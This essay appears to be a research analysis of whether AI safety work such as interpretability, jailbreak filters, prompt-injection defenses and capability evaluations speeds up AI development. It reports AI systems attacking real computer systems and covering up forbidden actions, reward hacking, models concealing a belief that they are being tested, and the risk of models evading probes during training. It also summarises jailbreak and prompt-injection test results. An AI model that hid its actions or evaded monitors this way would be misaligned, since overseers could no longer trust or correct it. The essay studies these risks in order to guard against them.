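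Under the plan quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs and work on alignment. The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who are supposed to use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly approached Goodfire about buying the company, but Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

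"Bottleneck" is still too strong, because companies have kept releasing more capable models without understanding them. Critch's forecast that the field would have made most of the progress it needs by 2030 also looks optimistic. Interpretability has more conference papers than the other safety areas, but its two best-known teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from reverse-engineering models to problems on which it could measure progress, and Anthropic's team has since made a similar change.

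### Three routes to a more capable model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to concepts. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

The first route is debugging training. Each training example produces a gradient, which determines how the model's parameters will change. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a simple way to find out which features an example affects:

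score of feature f = average over tokens t of a(t) × (v · g(t))

Here v is the feature's direction, a(t) is how active the feature is at token t, and g(t) is the gradient with respect to the activations at that token. Suppose a feature for pirate speech has activity 2 at one token and 0 at another, and v · g(t) is 0.5 at the first and 0.9 at the second. The feature's score is (2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.9)/2 = 0.5. Goodfire applied this method to a text that does basic math in pirate language. Training on many such texts would make the model better at math but also teach it to always talk like a pirate, and the scores show both effects.

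Ai2, a nonprofit that releases open models, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used Ai2's training data and code to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader capability gains from the same training. Without this kind of tracing, a developer might have to discard useful data or repeat the training. Debugging can therefore preserve capabilities and save time, even when its purpose is to remove dangerous behavior.

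Steering, the second route, changes a model's activations while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation, v is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept. Nobody has to retrain the model, so steering is cheap to try. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model knew that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Other researchers have steered truthfulness, sentiment and character traits. Ngo's worry that the same operation could draw out more capable behavior is reasonable, but these examples mostly change how a model behaves rather than how much it can do.

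The third route uses internal signals as rewards in reinforcement learning. It has the most potential to raise capability, because it could provide training signals for tasks that no program can grade.

### A reward from inside the model

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used this route to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Finding the false claims in a long answer usually takes a strong model with web search, which is expensive to repeat throughout training. The Goodfire team instead trained probes to predict the strong model's verdicts. A probe is a small classifier that estimates a probability from a model's activations, such as the probability that a claim is false.

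1. Labels. Gemma answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out each checkable claim and searched the web for support.
2. Detection. One probe learned to locate claims, and another learned to estimate whether each claim was false.
3. Repair. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma sees it again in a separate context. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable reply.
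4. Reward. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The full reward is

 reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

An untrained copy of Gemma scores the first two factors. Because the factors multiply, an unreadable or irrelevant repair scores low overall even if the probe rates it highly.

After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. For each flagged claim, it wrote 32 possible repairs and used the probes to choose one.

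| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Repairs inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Repairs correct or withdraw false claims | 13 |

The reward training accounts for only part of the reduction in hallucinations. The untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31 percent with the same detection probes and its own repairs inserted. The probes caught only 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations, and the trained model mishandled 42 percent of those.

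The trained model showed no general gain in capability over the original. Its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, and rose from 72.3 to 73.0 on GSM8K and from 26.3 to 27.3 on GPQA. It also made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it did not become more accurate by saying less. On this evidence, the experiment made differential safety progress, if reducing hallucinations counts as safety. One weakness is that Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the results, although the team audited samples by hand.

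The method may matter more than this particular model. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818. They estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. They hope to use similar rewards to make models less sycophantic, and to shorten code and reasoning without hurting performance. Shorter reasoning makes a model cheaper to run, which is a gain in general capability.

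The probes also used information that the model could not express in text. Using them to choose among 256 repairs gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's text ratings of the same repairs. This is another case that the "leave the model fixed" rule misses, since a tool for reading a model can also improve its results. But the probes learned from Gemini's verdicts, so although the experiment shows how to copy a good judge with little compute, it doesn't show how to train beyond the best judge available.

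### Intentional design and the risk of evasion

Goodfire wants to extend this approach into what it calls intentional design, in which developers choose what a model learns from each example. In the pirate case, they would keep the math and reject the accent. A language model with a written constitution might eventually make these choices throughout training. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. Goodfire argues that intentional design would prevent unintended lessons, which developers now have to anticipate and dilute with more data.

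So far, Goodfire's techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviors. But it expects models to learn from fewer examples and developers to get "a dramatically better return to scale" from their compute. If it is right, intentional design would have a large direct externality. Goodfire says that it is not trying to build a general superintelligence, and that it wants to learn from specialized scientific models and speed up alignment. A more efficient training method would also help any customers who have other aims.

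The main objection is that training a model against a probe can undermine safety by making the probe unreliable. Suppose a probe detects deception and developers train the model until the probe stops firing. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or its activations may have changed so that the probe no longer detects it. Developers could not use the probe to tell which had happened.

Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way. In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so the new model could affect the reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its activations. After training, the probes chose repairs about equally well whether they read the frozen copy or the new model, though the team checked this on only one training run. Prasad and colleagues conclude that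 learning the desired behavior was easier than evading the probe in this case, but say further training might change this.

Goodfire's second reply is that developers could train with one set of tools and test with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a test before release can use slower and more thorough ones. But many interpretability tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that evades one might evade others. Goodfire acknowledges this limit and calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical.

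One critic on the forum LessWrong argued that choosing among parts of a gradient is safe only if researchers can identify every part correctly, since training will otherwise push the unwanted behavior into the parts they don't understand. Another considered the cycle of training and testing a major source of assurance, because it puts no pressure on a model's internals to look good. A more sympathetic commenter cited human compassion as evidence that some designs could work, but said researchers lack a theory of which ones. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, which suggests that the brain ties rewards to internal beliefs, and compassion usually survives into old age.

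The hallucination experiment is a favorable test for Goodfire because a web search can show whether a claim is true. Developers can't check a model's motives this way, so they might not notice if training had taught the model to hide them. If that happened, the safety benefit S could be negative while the acceleration A was positive, the worst combination in S − x·A. A funder should therefore judge training on internal signals separately from research that only reads them.

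Detection without training can still affect capability. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. A developer who removes the reward for detected cheating gets a more honest model that probably also learns more of the intended skill.

### The debate over publication

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) asks whether findings in the field could advance capabilities faster than alignment. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network in terms of the computations inside it. Hobbhahn and Chan see no general answer and would decide whether to publish case by case, mainly by comparing how much a result helps alignment with how much it helps capabilities.

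Several commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post favored publishing almost everything. One reasoned that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so a finding that reaches everyone should help the smaller field more in relative terms. This commenter also thought it is hard to improve training by accident when so many people are trying on purpose. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne wanted to recruit academics into the field because they would otherwise publish capability research.

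Another commenter thought that current interpretability was harmless only because it was not yet good. If a tool explained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, well enough for a programmer to rewrite it by hand in ordinary code, that understanding would help enormously with alignment, but it would also help people build stronger systems. The commenter expected the two benefits to grow roughly in proportion and doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would favor safety.

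Commenters also disagreed about whether interpretability work helps train capability researchers. One pointed out that machine-learning courses use the work of Chris Olah, a founder of the field. This commenter offered to bet at 2 to 1 that engineers would rank some of it among the ten most useful things to read, but no one seems to have surveyed them. Another commenter thought that courses choose Olah's work because it is interesting and well presented, and that engineers learn more from advice about debugging and software libraries.

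The same advocate of caution guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities research by about 10 percent, and the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. A 10 percent change in speed amounts to six months over five years. Another commenter quoted an argument that public tools might bring capabilities forward by the same amount, but that this would be worthwhile if everyone could then look inside their models. Tools get better when thousands of people use and repair them, so secrecy would slow the safety benefit too. If both guesses are right, the tools would be worth publishing only if they reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.1 to 1 percentage point.

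*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* takes a middle position. It supports the research but argues that people should admit there is a tradeoff, and it favors keeping a finding private if it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. Trusted researchers at different organizations could still share such findings with each other.

The leading laboratories publish a great deal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) came with training code for a new Anthropic method and trained versions for popular open models. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) came with both for an improved tool that reads out the concepts a model uses partway through its computation. Goodfire intends to publish lessons from its work at OpenAI. No leading laboratory appears to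 have published a rule for deciding which interpretability findings to withhold, and outsiders can't tell how much each one withholds.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better.

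Natural language autoencoders are an example of such translation. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't directly require the description to be true or readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as training went on. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

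Lindsey gives two main reasons for the change, both about current models. First, newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning will miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behavior.

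Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activations. These monitors leave the model unchanged, so they have almost no direct externality, but they can make a model easier to release. A company that can catch misbehavior as it happens may let its agents work with less human supervision, including on AI research. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, so probably few release decisions depend on them today. As the monitors improve, both this indirect externality and the safety benefit will probably grow.

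Investigating failures can also speed up development, because a company that can quickly explain a failure like the Hugging Face break-in can end any pause in training sooner. This could be harmful if the explanation is plausible but mistaken, since the company would then release the system sooner without making it safer. If the explanation leads to a real repair, the company resumes with a safer system.

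Lead times are probably short for monitors and debugging tools, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire all have commercial reasons to build them. An outside researcher working on the same tools would change little. Fewer well-funded teams are now trying to understand models completely, so success there would have a longer lead time. It would also help developers most in designing better models. The most neglected part of interpretability may therefore have a small chance of a very large capability externality, and the decision whether to publish would matter most there.

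## Adversarial robustness and jailbreak defenses

Filters against jailbreaks already affect companies' decisions about whether to release a model, while few companies yet rely on interpretability for those decisions. Adversarial robustness is therefore a good test of whether research can speed up AI without making any model more capable. Dan Hendrycks and Paul Christiano argued about this in January 2023.

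### The exchange between Hendrycks and Christiano

In the LessWrong post *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Altman called capabilities and alignment "almost the same thing", since progress on each had helped the other. Christiano replied in a comment that what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability. Christiano argued that making them smarter sooner doesn't help with that, because the weaker systems were never going to kill anyone on purpose. But Christiano also thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that makes AI more useful, which would mean giving up work on robustness and RLHF, for example.

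Hendrycks answered that researchers don't have to give up work on adversarial robustness, because most of it doesn't improve a model's general capabilities. Christiano objected that unreliability keeps companies from using machine learning in many applications, so any research that makes practical systems more robust also makes products more valuable.

Hendrycks meant direct externalities and Christiano meant indirect ones, so they could both be right about the same method. Hendrycks also told Christiano that he doesn't equate general capability with commercial value.

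Hendrycks accepted that companies are more likely to deploy systems that look safe, and that this could bring a catastrophe closer. He thought the effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also thought the argument was too broad, because it would apply even to talking about catastrophic risk, which draws attention to AI and might attract investment. General capabilities have the advantage of being measurable.

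Christiano also thought the effect was small. He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up progress by less than 1 percent. Robustness accounts for about 13 percent of the safety papers in the conference count described earlier. If it also accounted for 13 percent of that speedup, it would bring AI forward by less than half a day per year.

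Hendrycks and Christiano disagreed mainly about how to choose projects. Hendrycks wanted researchers to minimize capability externalities, because commercial incentives and motivated reasoning make it too easy to justify capability work. Christiano wanted them to weigh harms against benefits, and would accept a little acceleration for a lot more safety. If a product causes a rush of investment, he would blame the company that created the hype, not the researchers who made the product viable. He pointed to Anthropic as a better model, since it had trained a chatbot much like ChatGPT well before ChatGPT's release and used it for research without publicity.

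Christiano's guess assumes that safety research affects the pace of AI roughly in proportion to the number of people doing it. A small team could have a much larger effect if its work determined when a company could sell its best model.

### What adversarial training costs

On the direct side, the evidence from image models mostly supports Hendrycks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form:

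minimize over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ is the network's parameters, and L is the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. The change to the picture is δ, and ε limits its size. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on x, whereas adversarial training minimizes the loss on whichever altered picture within the limit has the highest loss. This takes more computation because each training step includes a search for that picture.

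Madry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The training raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 3.5 to 45.8 percent but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 95.2 to 87.3 percent.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using two kinds of evidence:

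- One strong clue points to the right answer 95 percent of the time, and a small change to the picture cannot alter it.
- Each of 10,000 weak clues is a random number with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs.

A single weak clue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and a mean three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who can shift every weak clue by 0.06 can give each cat picture the average expected of a dog picture, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack, because it ignores the weak clues, but it loses the accuracy they add on ordinary pictures.

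Adversarial training has occasionally improved performance on ordinary tasks. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes training a network on both ordinary and adversarially altered images, with separate normalization statistics for each. This raised one strong model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 percentage points. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found that robust models, though less accurate on ImageNet, often did better than standard ones after further training on a different task.

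So the direct externality isn't zero, even for images. Hendrycks would consider it too large if robustness research became the best way to improve accuracy on ImageNet. Capability researchers would then flood into the area, and he thought safety researchers should work on something else. That hasn't happened. Robustness also remained difficult. Dan H, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the best model on a public leaderboard still got fewer than half of ImageNet pictures right after barely perceptible changes.

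Language models are a harder case. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that training on automated attacks adds little general capability, but made an exception for difficult text written by people. One likely reason is that questions that fool a model often cover something it doesn't understand, so their answers are useful training data. Dan H had seen no experiment showing that researchers could pursue this kind of work with only limited capability externalities.

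Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, tried a narrower version in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The team trained a classifier to recognize story continuations in which someone gets hurt, then trained it further on mistakes that contractors found. Afterward, contractors using a software tool needed 26 minutes to find a new mistake, up from 13, and the classifier performed as well as before on ordinary text. The experiment did not measure general capability, but a classifier that only recognizes injuries would do little to help a developer build a more capable model.

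### Filters around the model

Many current defenses against jailbreaks have the same advantage, because they use separate classifiers instead of changing the model. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. If either classifier estimates that the probability of serious harm is above a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests.

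Anthropic's version begins with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. The rules might allow questions about common household chemicals but forbid help with chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had a language model turn these rules into a large set of artificial requests and answers, varied the wording and language, and trained the classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

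In a test of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86 percent succeeded against a Claude model without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and made the model 23.7 percent more expensive to run.

In more than 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version of the system, human testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic put an improved version online for about a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

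*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made the defense much cheaper. The new system judges each answer together with the request that led to it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. Doing this with a large classifier for every exchange would be expensive, so a small one screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. The average cost per exchange is

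cost = c₁ + q·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the small classifier, c₂ is the cost of the large one, and q is the share of exchanges that the small one passes on. If the small classifier adds 0.5 percent to the cost of running the model, the large one adds 25 percent, and 2 percent of exchanges need it, the total is only 1 percent. The team also used probes that read the main model's activations, which it computes anyway.

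The finished system needed one-fortieth as much computation as a large classifier that reads every exchange, and it refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. At 10 million conversations a day, that would be 5,000 refusals, and refusing an additional 0.38 percent would add 38,000.

None of this makes the main model more intelligent. The first version made it substantially more expensive to use, and the second mostly removed that cost, so the direct externality is close to zero or slightly negative. But a company needs a cheap filter that rarely bothers customers in order to sell a model that could otherwise help someone build a weapon.

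### Safeguards as a condition of release

Several companies have safety frameworks that state what they will do when a model reaches dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology. Anthropic first applied its stricter standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give real help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with classifiers meant to block such help.

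Anthropic went further in November 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause is separate from Anthropic's delay to its next training run. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei also proposes that the law block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

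The pause is direct evidence for Christiano's side of the exchange. While it lasts, a researcher who improves Anthropic's filters helps the company sell its new models sooner. The pause also fits Critch's assumption that companies wait for a fixed level of reliability. If Anthropic holds its filters to such a standard, better research will lead to an earlier release with the same level of protection.

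Releasing a model earlier doesn't necessarily advance AI progress by the same amount of time, though. The pause covers general release, so Anthropic can still use new models internally, including for capabilities research after the 14-day wait. It also isn't short of money for its next model. Ortutay reports that it had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. If a month of extra sales sped up AI progress by 1 percent during that month, it would save about a third of a day. The effect would be larger if researchers at other companies used the new model to build their own.

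Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected the pause to be very costly. They may have expected it to be short, or thought that a reputation for caution would attract customers. One day's share price is weak evidence for either explanation, but it suggests that lost sales are a poor guide to how much a pause slows a company down.

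### Prompt injection and the sale of agents

Customers have a stronger reason to demand defenses against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. A jailbroken chatbot gives a bad answer to the person who attacked it, whereas prompt injection can make an agent harm its own user, for example by sending private email to a stranger.

Anthropic's browser agent shows how such defenses can affect a release. In August 2025 the company offered it to only 1,000 users at first, largely because of prompt injection. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. By November, attacks on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about 1 percent of the time in a different test with a more persistent attacker, and Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on its most expensive individual plan. The company still described that rate as a meaningful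 risk.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even the lowest of these rates may be too high for some buyers. If each attack has a 0.5 percent chance of success and an agent meets 200 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

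1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Few users will face 200 skilled attacks, but a company that lets thousands of agents read its incoming mail might. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised organizations to block AI browsers for now, partly because of this risk. Defenses that led organizations to lift such blocks would have a real indirect externality.

Some defenses also make agents less useful. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone. A second model reads outside text but cannot use tools, and ordinary software checks where each piece of information came from before allowing an action. This design guarantees protection against certain attacks, but the system completed only 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an undefended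 agent. As with adversarial training, the direct externality is negative, though a bank might prefer the less capable agent because of that protection.

### Would companies release anyway?

One objection is that companies would sell their products without good defenses. OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025 and wrote two months later that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. DeepSeek's R1 model spread around the world in January 2025 even though it refused none of the 50 harmful requests in a jailbreak test by Cisco researchers. Google is a more mixed case, because unreliability did delay its chatbot. The interviewer in *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* mentions that Google had told its staff the chatbot was too imperfect to release and could harm the company's reputation. Competition from ChatGPT ended the delay, and Google opened a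 chatbot to the public in March 2023, before anyone had solved the problem.

If a company would release its model anyway, a better defense doesn't speed up anything, and it protects people who would otherwise have had a less safe product. If the company would wait, the defense brings the release forward but adds less protection. Let p be the probability that the company would wait, R the reduction in risk if it wouldn't, and a the acceleration in months if it would. Then

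net benefit = (1 − p)·R − x·p·a

where x is again the risk that each month of acceleration adds. Suppose that R is 4, a is 0.2 and x is 3. The net benefit is 4 for a company that would certainly release anyway and 1.7 for one that is equally likely to do either. For a company that would certainly wait, it is −0.6. With these numbers, the research is worthwhile unless the chance of waiting is above 87 percent.

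On this calculation, defenses do the most good at the least careful companies, but the evidence that defenses speed up releases comes from one of the more careful ones. The formula probably undervalues research for careful companies, because it assumes they can wait forever. A company losing customers to less cautious rivals may lower its standard, as Google seems to have done. A good filter can prevent that if it arrives in time.

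Published defenses can also spread to other companies. Amodei hopes that other companies will adopt safety methods once somebody has shown that they work, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants AI companies to compete on safety. A cheap filter is easier to copy than an expensive one, so the work that made classifiers cheaper may do more for safety at other companies than making them more accurate would.

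Lead times are probably short for filters and prompt-injection defenses, since every large developer has a commercial reason to build them. An outside researcher would have more counterfactual impact on open models, whose weights anyone can download, because users can run them without a filter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense built into the model itself by removing text about biological threats from its training data. Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained this way resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Developers of open models lose little revenue when somebody misuses their work, so they have less reason to pay for research on such defenses.

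## Dangerous-capability evaluation

Companies have to test what a model could help an attacker do before they can decide which safeguards it needs. People often place this work among the areas with the smallest capability externalities, because an evaluator measures a finished model without changing it.

Developers can train toward an evaluation, reuse its tasks and scoring programs for reinforcement learning, copy its methods for drawing out a model's full ability, and show its results to investors. The best-documented cases of such use involve measurements of general capability, so they probably overstate the externalities of tests for a specific danger, such as whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

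### Tests as targets

A test gives developers a skill to improve and a way to measure their progress. David Rein, a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, said on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that models usually do badly on a new benchmark, then people keep improving them until scores reach the ceiling. Scores on GPQA, a benchmark Rein helped write, followed this pattern.

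FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, caused more concern because a developer had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. OpenAI's o3 model set a record on it the next month, and only then did Epoch AI reveal that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms:

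- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it gets only the problems.
- Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers.
- Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

Epoch AI admitted that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known these details, and promised to tell future contributors in advance. Epoch AI cofounder Tamay Besiroglu wrote in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. OpenAI also denied using the material to guide o3's development. The news site The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's reported score but could not vouch for it before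 testing the model on the holdout set.

Training on the answers would mostly have inflated the score, but using the problems to choose between training methods could have produced a real gain in capability. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't clearly rule out this use. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either. As of June 2026, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

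### Tasks as training environments

Developers who train an agent with reinforcement learning need an environment in which it can act and a program that scores the result. Evaluators often need the same things. According to Epoch AI, a single environment can be used for reinforcement learning, benchmarking, and fine-tuning on successful attempts. An employee of a startup that sells environments estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to 1.

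Demand for training environments is strong, but companies can buy them from specialists instead of adapting a safety test. There seems to be no public case of a developer training on a named dangerous-capability test, though a developer would have little reason to announce it.

Mechanize shows how skills used to measure AI capabilities can also be used to train AI systems. Besiroglu and two other Epoch AI employees, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, launched the startup in April 2025 to build work environments, benchmarks and training data for automating the whole economy, starting with software development. According to The Decoder, agents practice in simulated offices with email, chat, browsers and code editors, and receive rewards or penalties for their work.

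Mechanize's launch embarrassed Epoch AI, which Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) reports concern that the launch would damage Epoch AI's reputation, and a sarcastic comment from one of its directors. There is no public evidence that Mechanize used Epoch AI's tasks, so the case is better evidence of an externality through staff. People who had studied what AI could not yet do went on to sell environments for training it to do those things. Other startups sell similar environments, so the lead time was probably short.

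### Drawing out a model's full ability

An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger has to try hard to make the model succeed, because a poor prompt or a missing tool could hide an ability that an attacker would find. This is called elicitation. METR combines each model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the team chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of tasks, then makes six attempts at each task in a larger, separate set.

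Better scaffolds also make better products. *2026*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, attributes the popularity of agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code partly to their well-engineered scaffolds. METR publishes its advice on elicitation and its research on how much such improvements add to a model's abilities, so developers can learn from its work.

But the scaffolds METR chooses from include Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so evaluators also learn from developers. Companies that sell agents have far more money to spend on improving them than evaluators do, and would probably find most elicitation techniques soon without their help.

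In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano similarly argued that evaluators should share their results even when this reveals small improvements in agent design. He noted that people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting several times within two months of GPT-3's release. Conjecture cites the technique's slow spread as evidence of long lead times, but Christiano thought it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. If he is right, an evaluator who published it would have sped up AI very little.

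### METR's chart and investors

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein says METR chose these fields partly because they are relevant to catastrophic risks.

METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

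P(success) = σ(β·log₂(h/t))

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the time horizon, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the function used earlier for reward models. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 88 percent chance at a half-hour task, 50 percent at a two-hour task and 12 percent at an eight-hour task.

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, the doubling time has since fallen to three or four months. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the best score, and Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or ending.

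Investors also use the chart, as in Sequoia's January 2026 essay, which recommends betting on the exponential improvement of long-running agents. The essay extends METR's trend to 2034, when agents could do tasks that would take a person a year, and to 2037, when they could do tasks that would take a century. At seven months per doubling, a hundredfold increase takes just under four years (log₂100 ≈ 6.6 doublings).

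That same month, METR (2026) called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because most human projects of that length require collaboration and none of METR's tasks do. As of May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

METR's researchers told the newspaper that they are not rooting for any outcome and want policymakers and the public to understand AI progress in time to make good decisions. METR accepts free computing credits from AI companies, but its money comes from donations. It has also published results unfavorable to AI companies, including a 2025 trial in which AI coding tools made software developers 19 percent slower. A follow-up in early 2026 estimated that the tools now made developers about 20 percent faster.

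The chart's effect on the pace of AI is hard to estimate. It cannot have caused the progress from 2019 to early 2025, because METR hadn't published it yet. Progress has been faster since then, but new training methods and investment that would have happened anyway could explain the change. If the chart sped up AI by 1 percent, and investors would otherwise have waited a year for equally persuasive evidence, it would have brought later systems forward by 3.7 days under the g × L formula.

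Christiano's overhang argument also applies here, since slower progress later would offset part of any such acceleration. If speeding up by one day now slows later progress by c days, and each later day is worth k times as much for safety, then

net value of the trade = k·c − 1

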